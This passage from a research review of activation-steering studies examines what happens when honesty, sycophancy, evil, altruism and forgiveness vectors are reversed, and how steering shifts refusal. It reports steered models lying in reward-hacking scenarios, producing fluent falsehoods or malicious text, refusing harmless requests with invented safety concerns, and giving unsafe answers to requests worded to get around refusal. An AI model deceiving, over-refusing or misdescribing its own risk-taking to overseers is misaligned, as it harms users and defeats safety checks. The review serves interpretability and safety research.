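On Gemma, the residual-stream vector did not reduce sycophancy, and on Llama it did slightly worse than random vectors in the attention heads. Most published steering vectors act on the residual stream, so we shouldn't assume that subtracting a sycophancy vector there will reduce sycophancy. The vector may have failed because Genadi and colleagues steered with the weights of trained classifiers, which can detect a trait well but steer poorly. However, Bajwa and Poesio found that classifier weights steered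 better than differences in means for sycophancy, though not for deception, so the choice of vector may not fully explain the result.

The order can also vary with the situation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports how often a model lied in six stories while researchers steered it along a direction for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The coefficients ran from −16 to +12. In a story about a stereo, the model lied in 25% of samples at −16, 45% without steering and 65% at +12. In a story about a résumé, the rates were 90%, 70% and 75%. Each rate comes from only 20 samples, so chance could explain the résumé result, but that story gives no evidence that lying rises steadily with the coefficient.

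### Training the two signs to be opposites

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) instead trained an edit meant to have opposite effects when its sign is flipped. The edit slightly rotates and rescales some of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, rather than adding a fixed vector. The amount of change depends on a coefficient α, and at α = 0 the model is unchanged.

The training data were 800 pairs of unfinished texts that differed only in whether they described the model as honest or dishonest. For each pair, Clark measured the gap between the two activations at α = 0, and then how that gap changed at +1 and −1. Training rewarded the edit when one setting moved the gap forward along its original direction and the other moved it backward. Further terms kept the probabilities of the next token close to the original model's, so that the text would stay fluent, and required the model's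 preferences at −1, 0 and +1 to fall in order. (Training leaves open which sign means honest, and Clark settles that afterwards on a small validation set.)

The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas that were not in the edit's training data, each with a Yes or No answer. One is whether to report a colleague who is using company resources for a personal project. Clark's score adds points for answers that flip in the intended direction and subtracts points for flips in the wrong direction and for flips on control questions unrelated to honesty. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, which is 6.9 times the 4.5 scored by simply telling the model to be honest or dishonest. More elaborate prompts written by another language model scored 13.0.

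Ordinary arithmetic vectors scored 0.0 on the same model and flipped no answers. Clark's explanation is that a mean difference finds a direction that separates the examples, which need not be one that controls behavior. That may be right, but the score counts only flipped answers, so it leaves out any shift too small to change one. Arithmetic vectors did better on Qwen3-4B, where they scored 6.1, compared with 2.6 for simple prompting and 9.3 for AntiPaSTO. On Llama-3.1-8B, AntiPaSTO did worse than prompting, scoring 9.4 against 19.9, even after Clark searched for better settings.

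It is less clear that the negative setting produces dishonesty. The main results are log odds between Yes and No, and a model that calls a white lie acceptable has expressed a view about lying, perhaps candidly, but hasn't told a lie. The edit was also far from specific, flipping 47% of Gemma-3-1B's answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favorite colors.

Clark found the same problem in another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, where the edit changed more than honesty. Moving α from −1 to +1 raised the log odds of the honest answer by 0.8, of correct arithmetic by 1.0, and of an arbitrary preference by 1.6.

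Clark also prints sample replies from OLMo about whether to tell a boss a white lie after arriving late, and they begin with "Yes" at all three settings. Clark describes the scores as changing in order, but the printed values fall and then rise (1.125, 0.625 and 1.000). AntiPaSTO is therefore good evidence that training can push forced choices in two directions, but weak evidence about fluent deception.

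Steering toward dishonesty often damaged coherence sooner than steering toward honesty did, but most of this apparent resistance to dishonesty seems to be due to chance in how the edit was trained. When Clark changed the random starting point over 500 training runs, only 8% of questions consistently favored the same direction.

### What is the opposite of sycophancy?

Honesty has an obvious opposite, but a model can stop being sycophantic in several ways. It could form its own judgment and give everyone the same answer, refuse to take sides, or contradict whoever is speaking. Panickssery's chat-model experiments include examples of more than one of these behaviors. With the sycophancy vector subtracted, the model told a believer in healing crystals that it had no personal beliefs and that scientific evidence was lacking. It answered no when asked whether all positive numbers are positive.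 The unsteered model also got that question wrong, so the example proves little by itself, but Panickssery noted that subtraction sometimes caused factual errors by making the model more disagreeable.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes independent judgment from contradiction. For each of 25 topics, a user states one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered YES or NO and then explained its answer. Without steering, it agreed both with users who preferred cats to dogs and with users who preferred dogs. If a test presents only one side, a stable opinion can look like sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but mostly disagreed that movies are better than books.

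Buchan took the average activation before replies that disagreed, subtracted the average activation before replies that agreed, and added the result at layer 8 with a coefficient of 2. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, its agreement fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. The model also agreed less often with users who stated plain facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. Agreement with true statements that had a similar starting rate, 96%, fell by 14%.

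The vector suppressed agreement in general, though it suppressed some kinds much more than others. A test that used only false claims would have missed this, because the model accepted fewer than 6% of the plainly false statements even before the edit. Agreement with true statements fell further when Buchan dropped the instruction to talk like a friend. Without that instruction, the model showed almost no sycophancy, agreeing only 5% of the time on the topics where it had previously agreed with users on both sides. A coefficient of 1 still cut its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

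This result is partly due to Buchan building the vector by contrasting agreement with disagreement, which shows how much the choice of negative examples matters in practice. The model's activations before sycophantic agreement and before factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets. The evidence comes from one compressed 8-billion-parameter model. Buchan tried to repeat the test on Mistral-7B, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a fair comparison. Buchan scored the generated answers only on whether they agreed.

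Becoming less sycophantic also differs from becoming more truthful. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. The cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.22, where −1 would mean exact opposites and 0 would mean right angles. Steering toward truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate before and after the user objected, but Gemma still abandoned the same share of its correct answers. Subtracting sycophancy reduced that share, though the flattery sometimes remained. In one reply, the steered model told the user, "You are absolutely correct to question me!", apologized, and repeated its correct answer about when *T. rex* lived.

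A vector made for a different purpose can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, each the average activation in the role minus the average for the default assistant. They compared steering with these vectors to subtracting a contrastive activation addition vector for sycophancy. Their main measure was the log odds between two multiple-choice answers to a philosophical question, one of which matched the user's stated view. On average, the three critical roles achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's reduction on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B.

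Kelkar and colleagues also checked for the problem Buchan found. They had Qwen respond to eight true and eight false claims, and an AI reviewer looked for the correct fact in each reply. The reviewer found it in all 16 replies with the sycophancy vector subtracted, and also with Skeptic and Judge. This is reassuring but doesn't contradict Buchan, because 16 claims are few and their sycophancy vector contrasted sycophantic answers with honest ones, not agreement with disagreement. A model that states the right fact somewhere in a reply also might still not answer YES to a true statement.

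Agreeable roles did not reliably increase sycophancy, even though critical roles reduced it. On Gemma, the vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the log odds by an average of +0.03, while Skeptic changed them by −0.71. On Qwen, a strong push toward Pacifist produced only repetitive loops. Gemma is the better test because Qwen already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

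In one example, the two kinds of measurement gave very different results. Gemma first responded sycophantically to a user writing as the philosopher John Locke, praising his ideas. When steered toward Skeptic, it wrote that it must "respectfully disagree" with him, but its multiple-choice answer to the same question didn't change.

The correct sign can depend on the model. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy on Gemma by adding vectors for two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but on Qwen by subtracting them. The Qwen result may partly reflect how easily steering disturbs that model, since random vectors also lowered its sycophancy score on average. Still, a researcher who had tested the Contrarian vector only on Gemma would have had no good reason to expect the same sign to have the same effect on Qwen.

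## Does reversing a harmlessness or altruism vector produce a malicious model?

Harmlessness has several opposites, and they aren't equally bad. A model could help its users do harmful things (compliance), give no weight to other people's interests (indifference), or aim to hurt people (malice). Suppose a landlord asks how to get a tenant to leave. A compliant model would help with a lawful or an illegal eviction, whichever the landlord asked for. An indifferent model would recommend whatever cost the landlord least, regardless of the effect on the tenant. A malicious model would look for ways to make the tenant suffer, even if the landlord only wanted the flat back. Malice can therefore do damage whoever the user is, while compliance does most damage when the user has bad intentions.

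A researcher partly decides among these when she picks the examples for a difference-in-means vector:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Where the reversed vector should push |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Complying | Compliance |
| Generosity | Self-interest | Indifference |
| Kindness or neutrality | Cruelty | Malice |

Experiments have to show whether the model then behaves that way.

### Refusal and preference

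A refusal vector contrasts refusing with complying, so subtracting it pushes a model toward doing what users ask. This removes a safeguard, but nothing in the contrast favors hurting anyone, and a user who asks for a recipe should still get a good one. Networks also seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

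Preference vectors bear more directly on a model's motivations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and estimated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the model's activations, then used the probe's weights as a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations on one task's words and subtracting it from those on the other's could move the first task's share of choices from about 1% to about 99%.

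Reversing this vector did not make the model malicious. When Gilg and colleagues subtracted it during open-ended replies, Gemma turned down harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. When they added it, the model asserted preferences of its own and dismissed some work as beneath it. A separate model rated the replies at the bottom of the scale for "evilness" at every strength and with either sign.

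The result changed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. Adding the vector then raised the average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions about the character itself, and subtracting it made Gemma sound like the ordinary assistant again. The vector apparently represents whatever the current character favors. Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma was its usual self, and below them when it played the evil character. Subtracting the vector makes the model averse to its tasks rather than giving it the opposite values. The steering also failed to carry over to a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where it shifted choices about a fifteenth as much, although that test used only ten pairs of tasks.

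### Persona vectors for evil

A researcher needs examples of malice to steer a model toward it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for making a steering vector from a written description of a character trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. It starts with five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 replies. The activations are averaged over each whole reply, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of replies.

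Researchers usually make an evil vector to subtract it, and Izawa and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues mainly did this. Chen and colleagues also deliberately added unwanted vectors during training, as described later. A sign error would add the evil vector instead. Tests that add evil vectors therefore also show what a reversed harmlessness vector made from the same replies would do, just as tests of deception vectors did for honesty.

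Izawa and colleagues added and subtracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), humor, passion and chronic helplessness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini graded the replies for the trait and for coherence. Adding a vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting it made the replies more neutral. Strong steering in either direction damaged coherence, but for all six traits the damage came at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when they added the vector. Steering therefore seems to produce malice only within a limited range of strengths, beyond which the model stops making sense. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found that traits were strongest at moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient grew. Misaligned behaviors peaked lower and faded sooner than changes of style did.

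Steering lowered scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the model's written replies incoherent. A team that checked an edit only with MMLU could therefore miss both a reversed sign and incoherent replies.

Izawa and colleagues kept the replies more coherent by steering just three attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. This helps when the sign is right, but with the wrong sign it would presumably make malicious replies more coherent too.

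### Why adding works better than subtracting

According to *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), Chen and colleagues observed that steering toward a trait is generally more effective than steering away from it. A simple explanation is that a nearly absent trait can't fall much further. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) provides evidence for this from 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Most traits were either already strong, in which case adding the vector barely raised them, or weak by default, in which case adding it amplified them.

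All nine traits about working as an agent, such as being ethical and collaborative, were in the first group. Steering raised their scores by an average of less than 4 points out of 100 in either model. For 19 general traits, which included sycophancy and sarcasm, the average gain on Qwen3-8B was 21 points. Zeng and colleagues used only positive coefficients, so they didn't test subtracting an ethics vector. But the pattern fits Luikham's fabrication scores, which had far more room to rise than to fall.

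*PERSONA* (2026) likewise attributes some asymmetries to traits, such as dependability, that were already near their maximum. It also reports that vectors for opposing traits point in nearly opposite directions. That is weaker evidence for a shared axis than it seems, because the prompts for two opposing traits can be nearly the same pairs in reverse order.

Tests on larger models have given mixed results. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b with seven persona vectors, using coefficients of 2 and −2. The models wrote short answers to school questions and graded such answers. The negative prompts asked for the opposite trait, so the evil vector contrasted evil with good rather than with neutral behavior.

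Models steered toward evil graded more harshly, and those steered away from it graded more leniently. On gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the evil vector raised the average mark from 0.525 to 0.758 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the two Qwen models, no vector changed the average by more than 0.03. Harsh marking is poor evidence of malice, since a strict but fair teacher also marks harshly. The higher marks on gpt-oss-20b show that even steering away from evil can have unwanted effects.

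Adding the evil vector also made gpt-oss-20b's own answers much worse, by 0.443 on the same scale. On Qwen3-4B, all seven reversed vectors lowered answer quality, including the one that should have made the model more factual. When both signs make the answers worse, the vector is at least partly acting as a disturbance. Qwen3-32B's answers did not change significantly in either direction. Larger models may be harder to steer, but Wu and Henriksson used the same coefficient everywhere without rescaling the vectors, so the steering may have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations.

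Safety training can also interfere earlier, when the researcher collects the examples. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies, so there were no evil examples for the standard method to average. Wu and Henriksson did obtain an evil vector from the same model, so safety training doesn't reliably prevent someone from extracting one.

### An altruism vector in economic games

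Indifference lies between compliance and malice, and economists can measure it in money. Sun and Zhang made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the steered model play six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. The other three games were the Trust Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about overfishing a shared lake.

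To make the vector, Sun and Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that favored altruism and five that favored self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The vector is the average difference in layer 20 activations between the paired answers.

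The self-interested instructions are for the model to protect its own time and resources, and to help when it gets something in return. None of them involves hurting anyone, so we would expect the reversed vector to lead to indifference at most.

Adding the vector made the model much more generous. In the Dictator Game, it gave away $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 at a coefficient of 3. Its offers in the Ultimatum and Apology Games also rose. Subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect. The model's choices became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but below that, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again.

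The model's reasoning changed more consistently than its offers. Sun and Zhang counted how often certain words appeared in an average reply:

| Word | Coefficient −3 | No steering | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (Dictator Game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (Apology Game) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

With the vector subtracted, the model produced a textbook economic argument that it should keep as much as possible because there would be no future consequences. This reasoning shows indifference to the other player rather than a wish to harm them.

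### Does selfishness have its own direction?

Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness doesn't lie at the negative end of the altruism vector. Besides the weak effect of subtraction, they cite the unsteered model's activations. They measured how far these activations lay along the vector under altruistic instructions, selfish instructions and no instructions. Altruistic instructions raised this value, but selfish instructions and no instructions gave similar values and similar altruism ratings. If selfishness were just negative altruism, selfish instructions should have lowered the value below the default.

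Sun and Zhang acknowledge another possible explanation: the model is already selfish by default. It gave away only $15 of $100, so its giving couldn't fall much further. The rise in giving below −2 could then come from replies that had begun to break down. At extreme coefficients, they saw mismatches between the stated reasons and the final choice, and occasional switches between English and Chinese. For example, if 70% of replies give $5 and the other 30% are confused and name amounts that average $50, the overall average is $18.50. That is more than the original $15, although the model hasn't become more generous.

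Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer effect from subtraction in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two Dictator Game prompts that were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that consistently distinguished the two conditions, and combined the differences into a steering vector for each layer. Under a neutral prompt the model gave away 46.4% of its money, which left plenty of room for a decrease, and giving dropped steadily toward zero as the coefficient fell.

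The vector also worked in games that had played no part in making it. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much of its money to invest with a partner, who may or may not return a share:

| Steering | Average investment |
|---|---|
| Vector subtracted | 2.8% |
| None | 16.4% |
| Vector added | 43.2% |

Here the model started about as low as Qwen did in the Dictator Game, and subtracting the vector still removed most of that small amount, so a low starting point can't fully explain Sun and Zhang's result. However, the two studies differ in the model, the examples and the measurement. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average amount from next-token probabilities, so the model didn't have to write a coherent argument. They also report the Trust Game only at coefficients of 1 and −1, which may be too small to produce a rise like the one below −2.

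The features themselves suggest how both findings could be true. Among those that Zhang and colleagues linked to strategy, about two thirds promoted words of self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", and one third promoted words of fairness, such as "split" and "equal". A vector that combines both groups can raise fairness and lower self-interest when a researcher adds it, and do the reverse when she subtracts it, even if the two have separate directions. (The separate features don't prove this, since such autoencoders often split a two-sided axis in two.)

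A player might also invest little in the Trust Game because it distrusts its partner. Sun and Zhang tested whether expectations about others are separate from altruism. They made a second vector from statements that other people are generous or selfish, and asked the model to predict what the other player would do. Steering with this vector changed the predictions more than steering with the altruism vector did. A model may therefore cooperate less because it predicts less generosity from others, not necessarily because it is more selfish.

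None of these results looks like malice. The Dictator Game can't reveal malice because the worst a player can do is give nothing, but the Ultimatum Game can, at least in the player who receives the offer. Rejecting a small offer costs that player money and costs the proposer more, so a spiteful player should demand more before accepting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, subtracting the vector lowered the smallest offer that the model would accept. Like a self-interested player, the model became less willing to give up money to punish someone.

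### When words and choices separate

Most tests of persona vectors grade text, and a model can sound more generous or more cruel without acting that way. In Sun and Zhang's Apology Game, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating, but the amount the model paid rose by only 50%.

The gap between ratings and choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang made a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved a player who had cheated or broken trust. Adding the vector raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a game where it could pay to punish the other player, and in one where it chose its partner. In the Trust Game, the steered model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and cautiously sent about $30 as a first step, while the unsteered model expressed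 sympathy for the other player's difficulties and invested more.

Subtracting the forgiveness vector had no consistent effect on the ratings. It barely changed them when the model chose between partners, lowered them strongly in the Trust Game, and raised them in some versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The negative examples recommended accountability and caution, so the vector contrasted forgiveness with those rather than with vengefulness.

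An October 2026 study of risk-taking measured the same gap more systematically. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questionnaires about their personality and attitude to risk, and separately made choices in two gambling tasks, in which they turned over cards or pumped up a balloon to earn more at the risk of a loss. Kocielnik and colleagues made vectors in nine ways and counted an effect only if it was far larger than random vectors typically produced:

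| Source of the vector | Questionnaire answers changed | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |
| The model's own choices in the task | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 tests |

The methods in the first row included Chen and colleagues' persona vector procedure. Steering with such vectors made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks. The task instructions seemed to change both self-descriptions and choices, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues, mainly ones about choosing larger quantities. The vectors from the models' own choices had a strong effect, but only 7% of it carried over to the other gambling task.

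Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed how much money the model gave away, so vectors made from descriptions of a trait can sometimes affect choices. Their examples recommended what to do in a dilemma, which may have made the vector more closely related to decisions than a description of a personality would. Still, we can't assume that a model which writes evil replies after steering would also choose to do harm.

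Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed choices with one that changed self-descriptions. When the signs matched, choices and self-descriptions moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A single sign error in such a combined edit could therefore produce a model that calls itself cautious but takes more risks. A safety check that relied on the model's self-description would give false reassurance. The experiments covered only single decisions, and they measured each effect as the difference between the results at coefficients of 1 and −1, so they don't show how much of it came from subtracting the vector.

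### Which traits have a coherent opposite?

The evidence that reversing a vector produces a coherent opposite is strongest for honesty, because subtracting an honesty vector made a 70-billion-parameter model state falsehoods fluently. Refusal also has a coherent opposite, compliance, by construction. Whether reversing a harmlessness vector produces malice depends on the negative examples used to build it. If they are cruel, the reversed vector can make models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write malicious text, within a limited range of strengths. Researchers have not shown that these models also make malicious choices.

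The effect of reversing an altruism vector is less clear. Subtracting it made Llama-3.1-8B's choices clearly selfish but Qwen 2.5-7B's only slightly less generous, and it made neither model spiteful. Subtracting a forgiveness vector at most weakened the trait, and only in some games. Subtracting vectors for evil, hallucination or humor mostly leads to neutral replies, with the trait weaker or absent. Wu and Henriksson's lenient graders are a partial exception for evil, and their evil vector was the one that used good behavior as the contrast.

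## Can a vector with the correct sign still push the wrong way?

Most of the effects described so far are averages over many prompts and concern the trait the vector was made to change. A vector with the correct sign can raise honesty on average and still lower it on some questions. It can also change traits with no obvious connection to honesty, such as the model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. The sign of the coefficient determines which way the activation moves, but the effect on the reply also depends on the prompt and the rest of the network.

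### Questions that respond in reverse

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages, but *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at each question separately. The researchers made contrastive activation addition vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mainly about personality, opinions and attitudes relevant to AI risk, and tested them on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. For each question, they measured the log odds of the answer showing the trait against the other answer at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these values and called its slope the steerability. On a question with a negative slope, adding the vector shifts the model away from the answer showing the trait.

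Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of the questions did. The answer format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that A and B stood for the trait equally often, but the models were still easier to steer toward one letter than the other. The easier letter was B in one corrigibility dataset and A in a dataset about self-awareness. Some of the reversals may therefore occur only in multiple-choice tests and not in free text. In many datasets, though, the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" left much of the variation unexplained.

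Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering at α = 1 with no steering on 36 such datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

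Braun and colleagues wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with added instructions or worked examples, but this did not solve the problem. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average and worked poorly on the same datasets.

### How an average hides them

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would have many reversals: how closely each question's activation difference lined up with the steering vector, and how cleanly the trait answers and contrary answers separated along that vector. Braun and colleagues found larger effects and fewer reversed questions where the differences pointed in similar directions.

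When activation differences vary across questions, steering can have the reverse effect on some of them, as in this invented dataset of three questions. The activation differences are (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and their average is v = (1, 1). For simplicity, we assume that adding αv changes the log odds of the trait answer by α times the dot product of v and the question's own difference (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). Before steering, the model gives each answer a 50% chance.

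| Activation difference | Change in log odds at α = 0.5 | Probability of trait answer at α = 0.5 | Probability at α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +2.0 | 88% | 12% |
| (2, 1) | +1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| (−2, 1) | −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Average | +1.0 | 69% | 31% |

The average effect is positive, but a third of the questions move the wrong way. Under this assumption, the average effect on the training questions can never be negative. The vector v is the mean of the differences, so the average of its dot products with them is v · v, the squared length of v. Here v · v is 2, and multiplying by α = 0.5 gives an average effect of 1. A few questions with large differences can therefore outweigh many that respond in reverse.

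A sign error would lower the average to 31% (last column) but improve the result on the third question, so someone who checked only that question would think the edit was working.

Im and Li found reversals with a different cause. Their theorem concerns only the average error and, as they point out, doesn't guarantee anything about a single example. On questions where the unsteered model already favored the intended answer, adding the vector lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviors they tested, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The same vectors still had the best overall scores because they helped so much on the questions the model had been getting wrong.

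Im and Li argue that the vector measures the step from contrary answers to trait answers, so adding it to an activation that is already where the trait answers are moves the activation somewhere the training examples never covered. Selection probably accounts for some of the drop, since they chose these questions for their high starting probability, which almost any disturbance would tend to lower. The classifier's vector slightly raised the probability on the same questions, but it was also much shorter. If Im and Li's explanation is right, an honesty vector that is too strong does the most harm to a model that is already honest. Subtracting the vector wouldn't necessarily help on such questions either, because the even term in the response to α can make both signs harmful.

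In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes unreliable steering to the method itself, because many traits don't lie along a straight line in activation space and so no constant shift can suit every input. The evidence is that poor alignment and poor separation correlate with unreliable steering. The same correlation would appear if a dataset mixed several behaviors, each with its own direction, a possibility Tan and colleagues raise.

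### Side effects on refusal

A vector can also shift the intended trait in the right direction and change something else. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model with nine vectors, for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and hostility to LGBTQ rights, and counted how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. None of the vectors was made to change refusal.

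With plainly worded requests, the share of unsafe answers typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests also contained wording meant to get around refusal, the share rose by as much as 57 points in some cases and fell by as much as 50 in others.

Whether a trait was good or bad didn't predict how steering toward it affected the safety of the model's answers. Steering toward sycophancy and openness generally made unsafe answers more common, which makes sense because both make a model more compliant. But steering toward coordination with other AIs made unsafe answers less common, as did steering toward hostility to LGBTQ rights, which also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

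Li and colleagues found that a trait vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction was a better predictor of its effect on safety. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They measured the effect on safety as the share of unsafe answers at α = 1.5 minus the share at α = −1.5, divided by 3. In one of the two settings with adversarial wording, similarity to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in this effect in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained 2% in that setting but 66% and 88% in the other two.

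If overlap with refusal determines the side effect, reversing a vector must reverse the side effect as well, because −v has the opposite cosine similarity. Li and colleagues observed roughly this at α = −1.5: the vectors that had raised the share of unsafe answers now lowered it, and the reverse. This has two consequences for the sign of an edit:

- Someone who means to subtract a sycophancy vector, and adds it by mistake, gets a more sycophantic model that is also more likely to help with harmful requests.
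- Someone who subtracts the vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights has chosen the sensible sign, and may still weaken the model's refusals.

However, this overlap accounts for only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the average change in unsafe answers usually shrank by only 15% to 25%. Researchers can therefore use overlap to rank vectors by their effect on safety, even though most of that effect remains without it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

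### Side effects that don't mirror each other

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about overlap in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviors, including empathy, use of analogies, caution about numbers and strictness in refusing, and tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were meant to change. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model graded every reply for all 67 behaviors. They measured a vector's effect on another behavior by the slope of that behavior's grade against steering strength.

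On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviors, usually by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, while random directions had almost no effect. Much of the change occurred because many vectors made replies either more elaborate or more terse.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. If it did, vectors closer to that direction would make the model refuse more, and the correlation would be positive. The correlations in the three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with margins of error that include zero but exclude values above about 0.2. Ong and colleagues conclude that a low cosine similarity to a safety direction is no evidence that an edit is safe.

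They also found a reason to doubt that similarity predicts side effects in general. Among pairs of behaviors in which each vector significantly changed the other behavior, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of the opposite-sign pairs held up in further tests. Cosine similarity can't predict these opposite effects, because the similarity of v to w is the same as that of w to v.

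This can happen even in a linear network because, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier, the vector that produces a behavior can differ from the one that measures it. Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (1, 1) for uncertainty, and the measuring vectors are (1, −2) for thoroughness and (1, 1) for uncertainty. Each steering vector raises its own behavior, thoroughness by 1 and uncertainty by 2. Adding the thoroughness vector also raises uncertainty by 1, but adding the uncertainty vector changes thoroughness by 1 − 2 = −1. From the cosine similarity of 0.71 between the two steering vectors, we would expect each behavior to promote the other.

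Steering one trait can also shift a second trait, even when steering the second does not significantly shift the first. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write more toxic summaries, and the summaries also became more negative in tone, but steering toward a negative tone did not make them significantly more toxic.

### Why the studies of refusal disagree

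The choice of model can't be the main reason for the disagreement, since both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B. Their designs differ in most other ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors per model | 9 | 47 to 52 |
| Source of the vectors | Answer letters in two-choice questions | Prompts that express or suppress a behavior |
| Test prompts | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests, with one borderline set in six |
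| Measure | Share of unsafe answers | Grade for each behavior, including strictness of refusal |
| Steered layer in Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
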